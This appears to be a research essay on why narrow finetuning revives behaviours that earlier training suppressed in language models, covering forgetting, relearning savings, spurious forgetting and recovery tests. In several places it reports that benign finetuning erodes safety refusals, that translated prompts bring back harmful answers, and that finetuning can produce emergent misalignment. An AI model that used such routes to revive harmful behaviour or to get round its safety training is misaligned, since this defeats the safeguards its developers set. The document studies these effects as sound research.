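# Why narrow finetuning revives broad suppressed behaviours in language models

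## What it means for a behaviour to be hidden and not lost

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) finetuned large language models to expand plot summaries into prose, using only the novels of Haruki Murakami. When given plot summaries of other books, the models reproduced long passages word for word from more than thirty other authors.

The passages must have been in the models already, left over from earlier training. Other behaviours return in similar ways. Models stop refusing harmful requests after further training on harmless material, and knowledge that engineers had tried to remove comes back. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues call the wider phenomenon "fine-tuning spillover", in which a small local change to a model alters apparently unrelated behaviour.

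### Weights, training and internal states

A language model consists of weights, usually billions of numbers, that a program uses to turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts these weights. For each batch of text, the training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight were increased separately, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. This update is called a gradient step and changes θ to θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

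Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines its loss as the average of −log p(next token | preceding text) over a vast quantity of unstructured text. Finetuning continues training on a smaller set of examples. These are often pairs of a prompt and a desired response, in which case the loss is computed only on the response. Finetuning also usually takes smaller steps. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) puts its learning rate at one to three orders of magnitude below that of pretraining. Safety training comes after pretraining and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. A suppressed behaviour is something the model could do before one of these stages and no longer does after it. A revival is the return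 of that behaviour through training that did not teach it.

Many finetuning experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze each weight matrix W and train a correction BA to add to it, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 holds 131,072, less than one per cent as many. A correction this small has limited room for new knowledge, so when a lot of old behaviour appears after LoRA training, most of it probably came from W.

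Narrow finetuning trains a model on only one kind of example. The essay *Narrow finetuning is different* points out that most of the model's behaviour then has no part in the loss, so nothing in the training keeps that behaviour from changing. This explains why the behaviour might drift, but not why it should drift toward something the model used to do. The essay also warns against generalising from such experiments to the broader mixtures of data that AI companies use.

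A language model computes internal states between its input and its output. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a list of thousands of numbers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A last step, the readout, converts the final state into probabilities. Since a state is a list of numbers, it is also a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties. For example, a state may lie further along one such activation direction when the model is about to refuse. In a method called steering, researchers add or subtract a multiple of the direction while the model runs and observe how the output changes.

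### Stored memory, accessible memory and savings

The idea that forgetting may be a failure of access is much older than language models. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, played lists of words to 929 high-school students around Toronto. The lists gave the name of each category before one or more of its members, such as "four-footed animals" followed by cow and rat. Half the students in each class then wrote down the words they remembered on blank numbered lines, while the other half did so with the category names provided. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without them.

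Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, so their memories held the same material when the test began, and the difference in recall had to come from access. Guessing explained little of it, since lucky guesses could account for less than a tenth of the gain on the list where the category names gave the smallest reliable help. The names raised the number of categories that students remembered anything from, but students recalled an average of 2.32 words from each of those categories with or without the names. Students had therefore lost access to whole categories, and a single cue brought one back, which resembles what happens in language models.

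Some memories return to no cue at all, and for these Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), had already found a measure. He learned series of thirteen nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without error, waited for anything from twenty minutes to 31 days, and learned them again. The saving is the share of the original work that he was spared:

saving = (time for first learning − time for relearning) / time for first learning

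Ebbinghaus, who was the only subject in his study, saved about a third of the original learning time when he relearned lists after one day, and about a fifth after a month. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, found similar results with one subject, who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

### Tests that separate hiding from erasure

A network's outputs alone cannot show whether it has lost something. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a formal reason. The readout limits how much of a fact is visible in the output, while the layers beneath it determine how much of the fact the internal states retain. Training can make the fact almost invisible in the output while the internal states still retain much more of it.

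Researchers can apply Ebbinghaus's measure to networks by counting the gradient steps that a model needs to recover a behaviour. A speech recogniser that has lost German may relearn it quickly because it is already good at recognising speech, so it should be compared with one never trained on German. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Lost but not erased*. They trained models on German speech, then switched them abruptly to French until their accuracy on German (25.9 per cent) was barely higher than it would have been with scrambled audio (25.4 per cent). These models then returned to 70 per cent accuracy on German in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models trained only on French needed, and 12.8 per cent fewer than models that had started with English. The saving was real but fairly small, and the models had mainly kept a low-level sensitivity to speech sounds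 rather than a hidden command of German. Slow relearning is poor evidence of erasure, because training may first have to undo whatever suppressed the behaviour.

Finetuning can also first hide a behaviour and then erode it as training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on English and French, then finetuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but adding French text back to the training data at that stage restored the language at once. After roughly a hundred steps, the model's internal states for French began to lose their structure, and relearning became markedly harder.

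In a parallel experiment with an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues traced the two phases to different causes. At learning rate η, a steady push moves a weight a distance proportional to ηt after t steps, while random noise moves it only in proportion to η√t. The time to reach a given distance should therefore scale with 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for noise. Suppression of the output followed the 1/η scaling and loss of the internal structure followed the 1/η² scaling, which suggests that finetuning suppresses a behaviour through a steady push on the weights and destroys it through accumulated noise.

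Held-out items are a better test than speed. Researchers retrain a model on part of the forgotten material, or on something else, and examine only items that the retraining data leave out. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact or a page of prose from other facts and pages, so if the item comes back, as the recited books did, the model had stored it. The test is much weaker for a general disposition, because a model might learn afresh from a few examples to comply with harmful requests, and then do so everywhere. The choice of retraining data also matters because retraining can teach what it is meant to reveal. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compares retraining on examples of the erased concept, on the whole original dataset, and on unrelated concepts only. Recovery was easy with examples of the erased concept, but those examples teach the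 concept anyway. The paper also notes that its recovery experiment doesn't establish how the recovery happens.

A changed prompt is the closest equivalent to Tulving and Pearlstone's category names, and it has the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged. If a rephrased question or a password brings an ability back, the ability was there, provided that the prompt did not give the answer away. If the prompt fails, that is weaker evidence that the ability is gone. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) nonetheless defines knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it, and as erased if they cannot. By that definition, several methods of unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge) do erase knowledge, although the paper acknowledges that a model can relearn some of it with light finetuning. Much of the evidence on revival concerns behaviours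 that prompts cannot recover but a little training can, so defining them all as erased would assume the answer to whether they were hidden or lost.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal states while the model's weights stay fixed. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or that it came from the training in question. Plantinga and colleagues found that probes for German sounds also did better on models trained first on English than on models trained only on French, so part of the apparent trace of German was similarity between related languages. To test whether the trace helped with relearning German, they exchanged layers between models that had lost German and models that had never been trained on it. Exchanging the lowest layers reduced the relearning advantage most.

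Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to statements it no longer gives as answers. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned facts one after another from repeated statements. It could no longer produce some of these facts in reply to any held-out question, yet the sentences stating them kept about 69 per cent of the log-probability they had gained when first learned. The failed answers mostly named the newest fact instead. This is good evidence that a trace survived, though perhaps only as a familiar sentence that the model can no longer use.

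The most direct test of whether a behaviour is hidden is to remove or restore a direction inside the model. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, finetuned a pretrained language model on new facts until its recall of old ones collapsed. They then took the change that finetuning had made to each weight matrix and subtracted its strongest direction. This restored most of the lost recall, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The control is necessary because undoing enough of any finetuning run trivially recovers the original model. A successful edit shows that the direction was blocking access to the behaviour in that model, but not whether other changes could do the same. Steering in particular can force a behaviour through a mechanism that finetuning did not use.

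### Four explanations and a null hypothesis

Jain and colleagues proposed that finetuning usually leaves a capability intact and adds a small learned component, which they call a wrapper, that changes its output. If the capability is a function f, the finetuned model computes g∘f, where g is the wrapper. In a model that refuses harmful requests, f would be the ability to compose the answer, and g would replace that answer with a refusal. They contrast this with two other explanations, that finetuning deletes the capability or that it amplifies a different one. If the wrapper explanation is right, training on any task for which f is useful should revive f within a few gradient steps, because only g has to be removed.

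Unlike a gate, which may cover only one capability, the common shift that Palit and colleagues describe hides many memories together. Suppose the internal states h₁, h₂ and so on correspond to a model's old facts. Finetuning on new facts moves each state hᵢ to roughly hᵢ + s, where s is the same for every fact. The differences between the states, which distinguish one fact from another, hardly change, but the readout now favours the new answers whatever the question. Subtracting s should therefore restore all the old facts at once, whatever their subject, and leave only the damage specific to each fact.

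Ji and colleagues explain the return of suppressed behaviours by the amount of training behind each behaviour. On their account, a finetuned model is elastic and tends to return to its pretraining patterns when disturbed. They compare the datasets to springs in series. The same force acts on both springs, so k₁Δl₁ = k₂Δl₂, and the softer spring stretches more. Dataset size corresponds to the stiffness k, and the loss of fit to that dataset corresponds to the stretch Δl. If pretraining used ten thousand times as much data as safety training, a disturbance should harm the fit to the safety data about ten thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. If they are right, even harmless finetuning will move a model back toward its pretraining behaviour, and the pull will grow with the amount of pretraining data.

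*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) reports a movement of this kind during harmless finetuning. Blocking it cut measured harmfulness from 19.0 to 8.5 per cent. Yet small, late stages of training also leave traces, so good behaviour can be hidden too. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), safety training works substantially faster the second time, a saving in Ebbinghaus's sense, even after other finetuning has weakened its visible effects.

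Unlike these accounts, recruitment of an existing general feature does not require that anything was suppressed. The model already has an internal direction for some broad trait, and strengthening it is an easy way to fit narrow examples that display the trait. OpenAI found such directions in GPT-4o using sparse autoencoders, which break internal states down into many interpretable features. "Misaligned persona" features were more active in models with emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow finetuning on narrow bad examples such as insecure code. Steering toward one of these features increased the misalignment, and steering away reduced it. If this account is right, the direction exists before finetuning, and strengthening it in the original model will produce the broad behaviour without any further training.

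The null hypothesis is that the earlier training stage erased the behaviour and the model learns it anew. If so, the model should relearn it no faster than a comparable model that never had it, and should recover nothing that the new data neither contain nor imply. Tests with memorised text and arbitrary facts can refute this quite cleanly. Dispositions are harder to test, because a few hostile examples might be enough to make almost any capable model hostile. Settling the question would require a comparison with a model that never acquired the disposition, which is seldom available because pretraining text contains many examples of hostile people.

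## Small networks that recover forgotten items

In the late 1980s, psychologists began testing whether networks with only a few thousand weights had erased arbitrary facts. In these networks, a pattern of numbers on a row of input units produces another pattern on a row of output units, often through a middle layer of hidden units. Every item a network learns uses the same weights, so learning a new item can spoil the answer to an old one.

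### Sudden forgetting and quick relearning

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught such a network the 17 addition sums that contain a one, such as 1 + 3, until it made no errors. They then trained it only on sums that contain a two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100 per cent to 57 per cent after one pass through the new ones and to 30 per cent after two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review by French (1999), reports that by the fifteenth pass the network got none of the old sums right. People who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first list much more gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the sudden loss catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

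Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, replicated the collapse and then looked for savings, meaning faster relearning of forgotten items. They trained a network for 40 passes on the ones, then 40 on the twos, and then retrained it on the ones mixed with the threes, which were new to it. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5 per cent to 86.3 per cent after three passes of retraining, and to 97.5 per cent after five.

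Performance on the threes was similar over those first five passes, so much of the quick recovery must have come from something other than surviving memory of the ones, perhaps from what the network had learned about addition in general. The saving appeared across the first 25 passes, over which the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A control network that learned both sets from the start showed no significant difference between them, so the ones were not simply easier.

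Hetherington and Seidenberg also found that the collapse depended on keeping the two sets strictly separate. When they phased in new sums gradually and kept some old ones in training for a while, the network still answered 91 per cent of the old sums correctly 35 passes after it had last practised them.

Networks do not always relearn forgotten items faster, however. French notes that later work found more severe forgetting in networks, and he describes a possible parallel in rats. Rats that had learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8, returned to 40 no faster than they had switched to 8. Rats that had learned both delays together switched between them quickly.

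### Retraining on some of the old items

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, tested old items that they left out of the retraining, whereas savings concern items that the network practises again. Their network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, and it learned to match 100 random strings of ten zeros and ones to other random strings. After 1,300 passes it made no mistakes. They then trained it for 400 passes on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original 100 pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much as the retrained 50. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten pairs and tested the other 90.

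Hinton and Plaut explained this recovery by noting that the network stores each pair across many weights, which it also uses for other pairs. Retraining on a few pairs therefore pushes all the weights back toward their old values. They had given each connection a second, fast-changing weight that decays to zero, so that the old memories would return only temporarily and the new ones would survive. The recovery does not require these fast weights, and the analysis applies equally to ordinary weights.

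They estimated the size of the effect for a simpler network without hidden units, in which random noise had disturbed the weights. At the start of retraining, a small step on one pair improves another pair by, on average, a quarter as much as a step on that other pair would. With 50 pairs in the training data, a pair outside it gains 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units. A pair inside gains 1 unit from its own step and 49 × 0.25 from the others, or 13.25 in total. The ratio of the outside pair's gain to the inside pair's is 0.943, close to what they saw in simulations of such networks, and it falls as retraining continues.

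The one-quarter figure comes from the overlap between inputs. Strings of zeros and ones contain no negative numbers, so any two tend to point in roughly the same direction. If the inputs contained −1 as often as 1, most pairs of long random inputs would be nearly perpendicular, and the transfer between any two would shrink toward zero as the inputs grew longer. Part of the recovery therefore probably came from a component that all the inputs shared. Damage along that component shifts the output for every item in the same direction, so retraining on any item helps correct that shift for all of them. This resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues later found in a language model.

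A shared component also makes improvement on the old pairs hard to interpret, because a network that had never learned them might improve on all of them just by learning what a typical answer looks like. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of Unrehearsed Items in Connectionist Models*, argued that earlier explanations had not properly separated this generalisation from recovery, which depends on the original learning. In networks with hidden units, they found recovery even where there was no generalisation. The amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back toward their original values, as Hinton and Plaut's explanation requires.

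### Training on unrelated items

In both of these experiments, the retraining data included some of the forgotten material. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, argued that training on something entirely new should usually help recover forgotten material too, at least for a while. The title refers to their fanciful example of a student who has forgotten some French and takes up unicycling the day before the exam.

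The argument treats the network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. At point A, the network performs the old task perfectly. Forgetting moves the weights to point B, at distance r from A. Training on an unrelated task then moves them toward point C, at distance R from A, where the network performs the new task perfectly. Performance on the old task improves at first if the path from B to C starts by moving closer to A, and so enters the sphere of radius r around A.

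If C is inside the sphere, the path always enters it. If C is outside, the path misses the sphere only when B lies on the cap of the surface that faces C. The edge of this cap is at an angle θ from the direction of C, where cos θ = r/R. Suppose that C is 1.41 times as far from A as B is, so that θ is 45 degrees. In two dimensions the cap is a quarter of the circle, and the path misses with probability 0.25. In three dimensions the probability is about 0.15. In n dimensions it is

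∫₀^θ sinⁿ⁻²φ dφ / ∫₀^π sinⁿ⁻²φ dφ

which tends to zero as n grows. The reason is that in a space of many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of C, so hardly any of the sphere's surface lies on the cap.

The same geometry implies that the benefit is usually small and brief. If B and C lie in perpendicular directions from A, at distances r and R, then the squared distance from A after a fraction t of the path from B to C is (1 − t)²r² + t²R². When R is ten times r, the distance falls by only about 0.5% before it starts to rise, and it returns to its starting value after about 2% of the path.

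The argument makes four main assumptions:

- Training moves the weights in a straight line.
- Performance on the old task falls steadily with distance from A.
- B is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere.
- The position of C does not depend on A or B.

Harvey and Stone acknowledged that real training violates several of these assumptions. The weights follow an irregular path, and when training on another task causes the forgetting, that task may push them in particular directions. Many different settings of the weights may also perform the new task perfectly. Training may then move the weights toward the nearest of these settings, and which one is nearest depends on B.

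They tested the prediction on a network of the same size as Hinton and Plaut's, again with 100 random pairs. They damaged its memory by training it on five new pairs, then trained it on five others, measuring performance on the original 100 throughout. Over 380 runs with different combinations of new pairs, performance on the original pairs improved in 241 runs (63.4 per cent) after the first pass, but in fewer than half after the fifth. When they instead damaged the weights with random noise of similar size, performance improved in 248 runs (65.3 per cent) after the first pass and was still better in a majority of runs after all 50 passes.

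This result is much weaker than the argument predicts. The network had about 2,000 weights, so improvement should have been close to certain unless C was very far away. Harvey and Stone blamed their simplified assumptions for the shortfall. They reported how many runs improved but not by how much, and all 380 runs began from the same trained network. Hinton also suggested that the new training might only reduce the variance of the network's outputs, which can lower the squared error without reviving any memory. Finetuning resembles the first experiment more than the second because it displaces the weights by training, and in the first experiment the benefit disappeared within a few passes.

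### A proof for linear networks

*Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) replaced the rough geometric argument with a proof for the case where a network relearns some of the old items. The proof covers linear networks, which have no hidden units and whose output is w·x, the sum of the inputs x, each multiplied by its weight in w.

Two items have inputs x₁ and x₂ of length 1, with overlap x₁·x₂ = c. With weights w₀, the network gets both right. Forgetting changes the weights to w₀ + d, where d is a random displacement equally likely to point in any direction. The errors on the two items are then d·x₁ and d·x₂, and d is scaled so that each has an expected square of 1. Because d has no preferred direction, the expected value of (d·x₁)(d·x₂) is c, so the errors are correlated exactly as much as the inputs overlap.

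The gradient of the loss on item 2 is a multiple of x₂, so relearning item 2 moves the weights only along x₂. It stops when the answer is right again, which happens when the displacement has no component left along x₂. What remains of the displacement is d − (d·x₂)x₂, and the error on item 1 becomes

d·x₁ − c(d·x₂)

Squaring this and taking expected values gives 1 − 2c² + c², or 1 − c². Relearning item 2 therefore reduces the expected squared error on item 1 from 1 to 0.75 if the overlap is 0.5, and has no effect if the inputs are perpendicular. The reduction of 0.25 is Hinton and Plaut's figure of a quarter, since long random strings of zeros and ones have an overlap of about 0.5 once scaled to length 1.

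The improvement is an average, and individual cases can get worse. With two weights and two random items, Stone and Jupp found that relearning one item improved the other with probability 0.68. This probability approaches 1 as the network grows, if the number of items grows with it. They also proved that when a network with n weights relearns n₂ items with random inputs, the remaining items recover on average a fraction n₂/n of what they had lost. For instance, when a network with 100 weights relearns 50 of its 100 items, the expected error on the other 50 falls by half, and simulations matched this.

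Training on an unrelated item differs because the original weights w₀ may give the wrong answer to it. Let m be w₀'s error on the new item, and let the new item's input overlap with x₁ by c as before. Training on the new item removes the damage along its input but adds the error m in that direction, so the expected squared error on item 1 becomes 1 − c² + c²m². The error on item 1 falls only if m² is less than 1, meaning that the original weights fit the new item better than the damaged weights fit the old ones.

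Even when m is large, the error on item 1 falls at first. With c = 0.5 and m² = 4, it falls to 0.95 when the weights have moved a fifth of the way, then climbs to 1.75. Harvey and Stone saw the same brief improvement and later decline in a network they had damaged by training. Stone and Jupp proved that learning new items never helps more, on average, than relearning the same number of old ones.

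### When relearning makes the other items worse

The benefit of relearning old items depends on how the network forgot. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), Stone and Jupp considered weights that decay toward zero instead of drifting at random. Forgetting then changes the original weights w₀ to rw₀, where r is less than 1, which shrinks every output by the same proportion. If the correct answers to the two items are y₁ and y₂, the errors are (1 − r)y₁ and (1 − r)y₂, apart from their sign.

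Suppose the answers are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The errors are then uncorrelated, however much the inputs overlap. As before, relearning item 2 removes the displacement along x₂, which changes the error on item 1 to (1 − r)(y₁ − cy₂). Its expected square rises from (1 − r)² to (1 − r)²(1 + c²). With an overlap of 0.5, relearning item 2 increases the expected squared error on item 1 by a quarter, whereas after random drift it reduced it by a quarter. Stone and Jupp found the same reversal in simulations with 100 weights. Relearning half the items made the other half worse, and the effect was larger the further the weights had decayed.

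When r is zero, all the network's weights are zero and it retains nothing it learned. Learning one random item then makes its answers to other items worse on average. The improvement after random drift must therefore depend on what the network had learned before, not on generalisation from the relearned items. Atkins and Murre had found recovery without generalisation only in networks with hidden units, but this comparison shows that it can also happen in networks without them.

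If the errors on the two items have a correlation of ρ, relearning item 2 changes the expected squared error on item 1 from 1 to 1 − 2cρ + c², where c is the overlap. This formula covers both kinds of forgetting, with ρ = c for random drift and ρ = 0 for decay. Relearning one item helps another most when the same change caused both errors. If forgetting had shifted both outputs by the same amount, for example, ρ would be 1, and with an overlap of 0.5 the error would fall to 0.25.

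### Limits for large models

The predicted recovery of n₂/n is tiny in a large network. If a linear network with a billion weights relearned a hundred random items, the others would recover one ten-millionth of what they had lost. Random drift therefore can't explain why brief finetuning revives so much in language models. If the revived behaviour was there all along, the training that hid it probably moved the weights in a few directions that affect many behaviours at once. Palit and colleagues restored old facts by subtracting a single direction from each weight change, which fits this explanation.

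The proofs also rely on the inputs staying the same. In a network with several layers, training changes the internal states that the later layers receive, so the overlap between two items can change while one of them is being relearned. Stone and Jupp warn that their results may have limited application to some nonlinear networks. French describes "weight cliffs" in such networks, where even a small change to the weights destroys earlier learning. Harvey and Stone assume that performance falls steadily with distance from the old weights, which is not true near a cliff.

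These experiments and proofs mostly concern arbitrary pairs, where one item's answer cannot be inferred from another's, so they are a poorer guide to general dispositions such as refusing harmful requests.

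## Tasks that language models appear to forget and then perform again

Language models sometimes lose a skill completely and regain it while training on something else. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark, one after another. The second task was to classify statements about US monetary policy as hawkish or dovish. Accuracy on it was 71 per cent straight after training, 37 per cent two tasks later, and zero after the fifth task, which consisted of school science questions. Training on the sixth task, numerical reasoning, brought it back to 62 per cent. Accuracy on the first task, judging the stance of Chinese social-media posts, fell from 57 per cent to zero after the fifth task and returned to 42 per cent after the sixth.

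The model that scored zero had probably stopped answering in the required form, since a model that knew nothing about monetary policy would still get some answers right by guessing among a few labels. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, traced a similar collapse to output format. Their model's accuracy on coding problems fell from 67.3 to 9.3 per cent after training on tool use, then rose to 61.3 per cent after training on mathematics, but they did not investigate why it rebounded.

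Performance did not recover on every TRACE task. Accuracy on the science questions dropped from 59 to 24 per cent after the next task and stayed there. A rebound can also exceed the original score. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's score on an object-counting test fell to 67 per cent of its starting value and then, two tasks later, reached 122 per cent. The later training must have improved something that the test measures, as well as restoring what the model had lost.

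### Invented people and their birthdays

TRACE cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because pretraining may already have taught the model part of each task. Zheng and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which they controlled all the relevant facts. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and trained a model from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 of them. They then finetuned it to answer questions about people from this group, which taught it to use facts it already had. Finally, they finetuned it on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in the earlier training.

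Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent. To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model saved throughout training, retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half, whose answers the retraining could not have taught. Accuracy on this other half stayed near 100 per cent for copies from the first 150 steps, and was still 96 per cent for the copy from the end of training, after 62,500 steps.

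The fall was measured by the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and the recovery by the share of answers with every token right. This difference in measures doesn't explain the gap, because the finetuned model ended at 11 per cent on the stricter one. The retraining was also longer than the collapse. One pass through half the questions about 50,000 people, in batches of 48, takes about 3,000 steps. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the facts survived, but not that a handful of steps is enough to recover them.

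### What "task alignment" explains

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, and they split performance into two parts:

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

Task alignment is the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. Performance would be better described as the product of knowledge and task alignment than as their sum, since a model with almost all of the knowledge and little of the alignment scored only about 10 per cent.

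A deeper problem is that the formal definition does not explain what the model lost. It counts knowledge as retained if further finetuning, on data that share no knowledge with the old task, can restore the old performance. Alignment is then whatever such finetuning restores. The word "alignment" also suggests that the model lost the format of the task, which does not fit the biography results, because the old and new questions asked for the same six attributes in the same form and the model answered the new ones with over 99 per cent accuracy. It must have lost something narrower, possibly the ability to use a question to retrieve facts stored as biographies. The new questions may not have required that ability, since the model learned the new facts directly from questions and answers.

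Zheng and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in the model's weights. For each weight matrix, they found the directions in which each stage of training had changed it, then measured the angles between stages. The first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier training on questions. Later steps changed them in nearly perpendicular directions, especially in the lowest layers and in the input embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The researchers concluded that the early steps undo the old alignment. The loss confirms this, because over those steps it rose steeply for the old questions while it fell for the new ones. The angles alone would not be enough, because an angle between two sets of directions has no sign and can't distinguish undoing a change from extending it.

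The direction that causes the forgetting may differ from run to run. Zheng and colleagues tried to protect the old answers by averaging the early gradient over ten trial runs and removing that direction from later training. Accuracy on the old questions reached 13 per cent at best, against 11 per cent without the intervention. The directions from the ten runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4, where 1 would mean that they were identical. Palit and colleagues had more success when they subtracted a direction taken from the run that caused the forgetting.

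Zheng and colleagues also tracked the direction along which the internal states vary most. It shifted during the first 150 steps and shifted again later, but the two shifts cancelled out. Since accuracy on the old questions was still 11 per cent at the end, the lasting damage must lie in other directions. Their theory allows for this. Suppose a layer computes Y = WX and training changes W by ΔW, where WᵀΔW = 0. Any combination of the old outputs has the form WXa, and its overlap with the change in output is

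(WXa)ᵀ(ΔWX) = aᵀXᵀ(WᵀΔW)X = 0

The change is perpendicular to everything the layer previously produced, so the old content is still present, but the added part can cause errors in the layers above. In a simplified network of L such layers with residual connections, the total shift is at most proportional to Lε(1 + δ)^(L−1), where ε limits the change to each layer and δ limits the size of its weights. Training fewer layers lowers this limit.

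That is why Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom layers, where the perpendicular changes were most pronounced and the shifts began. With the lowest seven layers frozen, and training stopped once accuracy on the new questions passed 99 per cent, accuracy on the old questions was 44 per cent instead of 11. They attribute this to the model having to reuse its existing way of handling questions when it can't alter the layers that support it. The result is good evidence that changes in those layers contribute to the loss. But 44 per cent is far below the 96 per cent that retraining recovered, and below the 77 per cent achieved by mixing a fifth of the old questions into the new data, so much of the damage must arise in higher layers.

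*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) gives a more specific account, in which task alignment affects only the first few tokens of an answer, so an answer that starts wrongly continues wrongly. This could explain why a model starts its answer in the wrong format, but it explains less about the invented birthdays, where the first token of the answer is already part of the fact.

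### Mistaking one task for another

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that a model implicitly infers its task from the prompt, and that finetuning skews this inference toward the tasks in the new data. If so, a prompt that needs an old skill but looks unlike the new data should recover that skill without any change to the weights.

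They tested this first on small transformers that solve regression problems. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs x and outputs y, where y = w·x plus noise, and the model had to predict y for a new x. In some pretraining prompts the hidden vector w came from a short fixed list, and in others it could be anything. The best prediction is a weighted average:

g × (answer assuming w is on the list) + (1 − g) × (answer from ordinary regression)

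Here g is the probability, given the prompt, that w is on the list. Finetuning only on the list made the models worse at the general problem, as if g had become too high. Kotha and colleagues then multiplied every y in the prompt by a constant and divided the model's answer by the same constant. If the constant is 3, for example, y = w·x becomes 3y = (3w)·x, which is still a regression problem, but the vector 3w no longer resembles anything on the list. This recovered some of the lost ability.

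The experiments on large language models used prompts translated into other languages, because most finetuning data are in English. Translation recovered some of the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened, and some of the reasoning ability that finetuning on code had reduced. It also brought back some harmful answers that safety training had suppressed. These results are harder to interpret than the regression test, because a model's skill in French may be partly separate from its skill in English, and English finetuning may never have disturbed it.

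Jiang and colleagues used function vectors, which summarise a task by adding up the average outputs of the ten attention heads that matter most to it. They reached a similar conclusion, that finetuning mostly activates the wrong functions and leaves the old ones in place. One of their results complicates this. After Llama 2 7B Chat was finetuned on a sequence of classification tasks, its average score on four general tests fell from 42.2 to 37.7 without worked examples in the prompt, but from 46.6 to 27.0 with five. Examples should make the task clearer, but the finetuned model did worse with them than without, perhaps because finetuning had also damaged its ability to use them.

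### Recovery just before a document returns

The order of training can also act as a cue. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) finetuned the billion-weight model Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in a fixed order, taking ten gradient steps on each and going through the sequence five times. On the second pass, the loss on the first article rose as usual while the model trained on the next ones, but it peaked around the sixtieth article and then began to fall. The model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten by the time it returned to the first article. When they shuffled the order on every pass, the loss kept rising until the article returned.

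Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery, but it seems to depend more on similarity than on prediction, because training on an article helped the one before it nearly as much as the one after. They reproduced the effect in a toy model with a slowly changing matrix P and a fast-changing vector w. In its simplest version, the loss on task i is ½‖Pxᵢ − w‖², where xᵢ is a fixed random vector. When training reaches task i, w still equals Pxᵢ₋₁ from the previous task. A small update to P moves Pxᵢ toward this value, and w then moves to Pxᵢ. Repeated passes bring the points Pxᵢ for neighbouring tasks closer together, and because the sequence loops, these points form a circle. As w moves around the circle, the loss on the first task falls before training returns to that task.

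The last-layer weights of Pythia-1B followed a similar path, a helix that made one turn per pass. The effect was also stronger in larger models. This mechanism needs a repeated sequence, so it can't explain the rebounds on TRACE, where each task came only once. Still, it is a clear case of unrelated training reviving a memory without any general release of old knowledge.

### Features that outlast outputs

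In image classifiers, researchers can replace only the readout. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, point out that reordering the features that enter the readout would ruin its answers without destroying any information. They trained a network on ten groups of image classes in turn. Accuracy on the first group fell from 82 to 21 per cent, but a linear probe trained on the final network's features still reached 65 per cent.

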